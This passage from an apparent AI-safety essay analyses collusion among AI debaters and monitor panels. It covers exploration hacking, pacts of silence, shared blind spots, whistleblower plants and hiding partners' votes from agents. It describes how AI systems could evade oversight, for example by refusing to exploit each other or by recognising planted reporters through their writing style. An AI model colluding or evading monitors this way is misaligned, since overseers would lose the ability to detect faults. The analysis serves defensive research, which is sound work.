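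One version, with an even weaker judge, came closer to testing collusion. The researchers told the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to persuade the judge to reach the wrong verdict. If both obeyed, the critic would defend a wrong answer and help the solver win the point. Training largely overrode the solver's instruction, and accuracy peaked at about the same level as with ordinary prompts. But the critic kept inventing errors, which made the judge's verdicts less reliable.

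This is encouraging evidence that a constant total can make even copies compete. But as Kenton and colleagues recognise, an instruction in a prompt is much weaker than a goal acquired in training. A model with its own goals might avoid trying certain attacks so that training never reinforces them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls this exploration hacking and suggests training one debater further while keeping its opponent fixed. If the opponent's score then fell sharply, the two might have been choosing not to exploit each other's weaknesses. The test would miss a debater that still refused to explore, so it would be better to train a different model as the attacker.

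Making debaters compete for a score also doesn't guarantee correct answers. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a debate design as successful only if every equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all questions. Even this standard may be insufficient, because many different arguments can win the same debate. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show that a debater can choose among those arguments to pursue another aim.

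### Are two debaters riskier than a large group?

One participant in the online discussion of Drexler's proposal found it convincing for large, carefully designed groups of AI systems, but not for two debaters without further constraints. The participant thought the probability that the two debaters collude approaches 1 as they become far more capable than people.

This argument has some merit, because each debater has to predict only one partner and no third system can expose them both. But greater capability doesn't give debaters a reason to coordinate if doing so brings them no benefit outside the debate, so the conclusion depends on their goals as well as their number. It is most plausible when both systems would gain from less human control.

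The same participant suggested using AI systems only to guide exact search algorithms. Clever hints make some of these algorithms much faster, and systems that colluded to give bad hints could slow the search but couldn't make it accept a wrong solution. This works only for problems whose solutions an algorithm can check exactly, which excludes many of the questions people would want to debate.

### Twenty overseers and one alarm

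A panel can easily coordinate on silence, but a single alarm breaks it. As calculated earlier, 20 members that each independently report a problem with probability 0.1 all stay silent only about 12% of the time, so the panel catches the problem 88% of the time. A shared blind spot can remove much of that protection. Suppose half of all problems fall in the blind spot and are never reported, while each member independently reports any other problem with probability 0.2. Each member's average is still 0.1, but all 20 now stay silent about 51% of the time, and adding members can't bring that below 50%. Similar training, a common goal or an instruction that all the members read could create such a blind spot.

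Members may also leave the reporting to each other. Suppose each member gains 10 if anyone reports the problem but loses 1 if it reports the problem itself, perhaps because it has to write up the evidence. In the symmetric equilibrium, each member must be indifferent between reporting and waiting, so the chance that all the others stay silent is 1/10. With two members, each stays silent 10% of the time, and both do so 1% of the time. With 20 members, each reports only about 11% of the time, and all stay silent about 9% of the time. The problem is therefore more likely to go unreported in the larger panel, although nobody is colluding. The developer can fix this by giving each member that raises a correct alarm a reward greater than 1, even if another member has already raised one.

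Panels that act on a single alarm will also stop many harmless changes. If each member raises a false alarm 1% of the time, a panel of 20 stops 18% of harmless changes. Requiring two alarms reduces this to 1.7%, but the panel then catches only 61% of real problems instead of 88%, even if its members' judgments are fully independent.

A developer can make a pact of silence riskier by planting a few members that always report. Rahman describes how the New York police placed honest officers in corrupt groups. There were few of them, but nobody knew who would keep quiet. If each member of a 20-member panel has a 5% chance of being a plant, the other 19 include no plants only 38% of the time. An agent that gains G if the pact holds and loses L if it fails would join only if G is more than about 1.65 times L.

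Idowu and colleagues propose similar whistleblower agents, as well as leniency for the first colluder to confess. Neither measure works if the colluders can recognise the whistleblowers, for example by their writing style. Leniency also depends on each agent trying to reduce its own penalty, so it would have little effect on copies that share a goal.

### Whose view should be noisy?

Noise that prevents agents from monitoring each other can also prevent people from monitoring the agents. Of the two signals compared earlier, the noisier one has an eleventh of the detectability of the other. A person relying on it would need about eleven times as many cases to be equally sure that a reviewer was lenient.

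The developer should therefore add noise to what the agents see while keeping its own view clear. Idowu and colleagues point out a similar conflict in markets, where transparency helps expose corruption but also helps firms monitor each other's prices. The European Commission, for example, had container shipping companies stop announcing price rises they weren't committed to. An AI developer could keep complete logs while hiding from each agent how its partners voted.

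People can't read all those logs, though, so they will probably have another AI system read them. That system would see everything, just like the mediator that helped agents collude in the theory of noisy signals. The developer would have to prevent it from sending messages to the agents and, as with any other monitor, test it with planted faults.

Limiting communication has its own drawbacks. The 200-character limit in Cahyono's experiment seemed to make collusion harder, but it made the rule impossible to follow, so the agents learned to accept work without evidence. Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 150 words because longer critiques overwhelmed the judge, but the limit also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly.

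Restricting who learns what may be safer than limiting how much each message can contain. A monitor needs the full record of the work but not the author's identity or history of favours. The author needs to know about a fault to fix it, but not which monitor found it. Withholding the monitor's identity prevents the author from singling it out for retaliation.
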